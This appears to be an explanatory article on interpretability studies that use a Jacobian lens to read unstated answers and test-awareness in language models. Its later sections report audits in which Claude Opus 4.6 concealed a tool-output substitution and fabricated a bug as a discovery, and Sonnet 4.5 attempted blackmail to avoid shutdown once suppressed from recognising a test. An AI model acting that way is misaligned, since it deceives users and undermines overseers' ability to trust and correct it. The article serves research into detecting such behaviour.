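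The signal was often faint. When the researchers required a rank in the top 10 instead of the top 100, the first readout fell to 0.12 in Qwen3.5-4B and to zero in the other three models. The logit lens rarely ranked the premise in the top 100, but it tended to rank it above the unrelated country. The Jacobian lens's advantage therefore depended partly on the researchers' choice of threshold.

An intervention gave better evidence that the premise was usable. The researchers added the lens direction for the original premise to the state of models that had switched. At the most effective strength, the original answer ranked first in 41 per cent of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 per cent for an unrelated premise. The intervention had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. The researchers chose the strength after seeing the results. Also, adding the direction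 for "Spain" tests whether a model can get from there to "Madrid", not whether it was already doing so without the intervention.

If these representations were knowledge the models failed to share, reading them out might make a group of models more accurate. The researchers let three copies of each model debate freely, then compared a vote on their stated answers with a vote based on the Jacobian lens. After the first round, the stated-answer vote was at least as accurate in every model, for example 78 against 70 per cent in Qwen3.6-27B. The lens vote did better in that model's later rounds, but by then the stated answers had collapsed for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

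### Information a model can report and information it only uses

Whether a model "knows" something may also depend on what the model can do with that information. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* borrows the idea from neuroscience that a small part of what the brain processes is available for speech and reasoning, while the rest works automatically. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar division in Claude Sonnet 4.5. J-space is their name for the part of an internal state that a few Jacobian-lens directions can reconstruct.

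In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The pattern was similar across eight passages, even though "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks.

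The readable representation controlled the model's statements about the language but not which language it wrote in, so the model must have used another representation of the language for writing.

A second experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. To break a line in the right place, the model has to track the line's length in characters. When it continued the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and exchanging the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the line's length, numbers appeared and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for only the first letter of the number, the exchange changed the answer from "F" to "S". The model did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

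The two experiments show that what a model can report can differ from what it uses. During the writing task, a lens could read "Spanish", which had no effect on the writing, but not the line length, which did affect it. A lens can therefore find an answer that plays no part in the current output and miss information that determines it.

Gurnee and colleagues also split the average vector for a concept into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part held 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping that part between two concepts put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. When they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the effect of swapping the remainder fell to zero.

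The researchers repeated the test on two-step questions, where the model has to use the concept without naming it. Exchanging the J-space part changed the answer accordingly in 61 per cent of trials. Exchanging the remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they held the J-space part fixed. This result is more informative than the one on naming, because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words, so exchanging the J-space part should readily change which words the model outputs.

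The method produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 tests that exchanged countries, months, animals or number words, and number words were among the least reliable. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them may not match the lens directions for number tokens. If a model miscounts, failing to change its answer with this method would therefore be weak evidence that it can't report the count.

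### What outside reviewers question

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues accept much of this evidence but question how much follows from it. Anthropic invited the reviews from neuroscientists, AI consciousness researchers and Nanda.

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long agree that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning, but they doubt the study has shown that these belong to one system. Some representations could be available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, through separate mechanisms. The lens could still find both kinds, because it selects whatever tends to promote later words. That selection might explain why the representations it finds have wide influence.

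They also consider the J-space only an approximation of what the model can report, because the lens is limited to single tokens and may give one concept several directions, such as separate ones for "Dog" and "DOG".

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory in neuroscience, wanted evidence that information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. Gurnee and colleagues then tested Sonnet 4.5 on blends of two country names. In early layers, the model's internal state followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network it settled near one country or the other. Both reviewers consider this evidence for the theory, but note that it is still unclear whether the model's capacity limits resemble a human's.

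Nanda accepts the study's main claims but expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. He thinks the lens is better for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

### Why an unspoken answer is not evidence of deception

Finding the right answer inside a model that wrote a wrong one shows a mismatch between what the model encodes and what it outputs. This is deception only if the model used the information to produce a misleading output. Most of the failures in the previous sections have simpler explanations. For example, there is no reason to think that Qwen3-0.6B's constant preference for YES was an attempt to mislead anyone.

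Words that sound incriminating in the lens output can have ordinary causes. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' audits, Claude Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's incorrect output with the correct value and didn't say so. The lens showed "hiding" before the tool had returned its output, and the researchers trace the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. After the wrong output arrived, the lens showed "secret", which is more suggestive of concealment. The transcript shows the undisclosed substitution, which would be a concern whatever the lens showed.

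The behaviour was also the main evidence in another audit, in which Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and decided to insert a fabricated one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it began to add the bug. These readings support the view that the model represented the bug as false, which makes an honest mistake less likely. Without the fabricated report, "fake" would have had many possible explanations.

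Auditors can get stronger evidence by removing the decoded content and checking whether the behaviour changes. Gurnee and colleagues did this in a test where Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down is having an affair. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the scenario as artificial. They removed the directions for these and related words.

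The model wrote that it was being tested in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none in 180. This is evidence that recognising the test had been one reason for the model's good behaviour, although it still did not attempt blackmail in 93 per cent of runs.

Nanda offers a less interesting explanation for part of the effect. Removing the direction for a word also makes the model less likely to write that word, and a model that hasn't written "this is a test" in its reasoning may then act differently. He still expects some effect beyond this. A useful control would be to block the words in the output while leaving the internal directions unchanged.

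To support a claim of deception, an auditor would need to show that the model can give the true answer when asked neutrally, that it gives a false one when there is something to gain, and that changing the decoded information changes which answer it gives. It also helps to compare the decoded words with those from similar cases in which the model is honest. If "fake" or "secret" appears just as often in those cases, their presence is weak evidence of intent.

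### Why a failed decoding does not clear a model

The line-length experiment shows that a model can use information that a lens doesn't find. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a lens could also miss misconduct, because a model that has practised a harmful behaviour enough might carry it out automatically, without the J-space.

Llama's results in *Silent Dissent* show that a low readout can be misleading. The readout of the model's original premise was 0.03 when its earlier answer was visible, 0.25 when that answer was hidden, and 0.20 in free debate. Taken alone, the 0.03 might suggest that the other agents had persuaded the model.

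The researchers also ran a test in which a coordinator told the models what to say regardless of what they believed. The models complied almost every time, so their statements did not show what they would have answered on their own. But the readout of the original premise was also low, at 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other three models, compared with 0.48 to 0.79 when each model had answered alone. A model told what to say may not compute its own answer, which would leave nothing to decode.

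An earlier version of the study tried to use a lens to read the model's preferred answer to a multiple-choice question directly. The researchers first tested this method on 1,000 cases in which the coordinator had told the model to report a letter other than its own, and the lens never ranked the model's own letter first. Without that check, they might have concluded that models which gave in to the majority had sincerely changed their answers.
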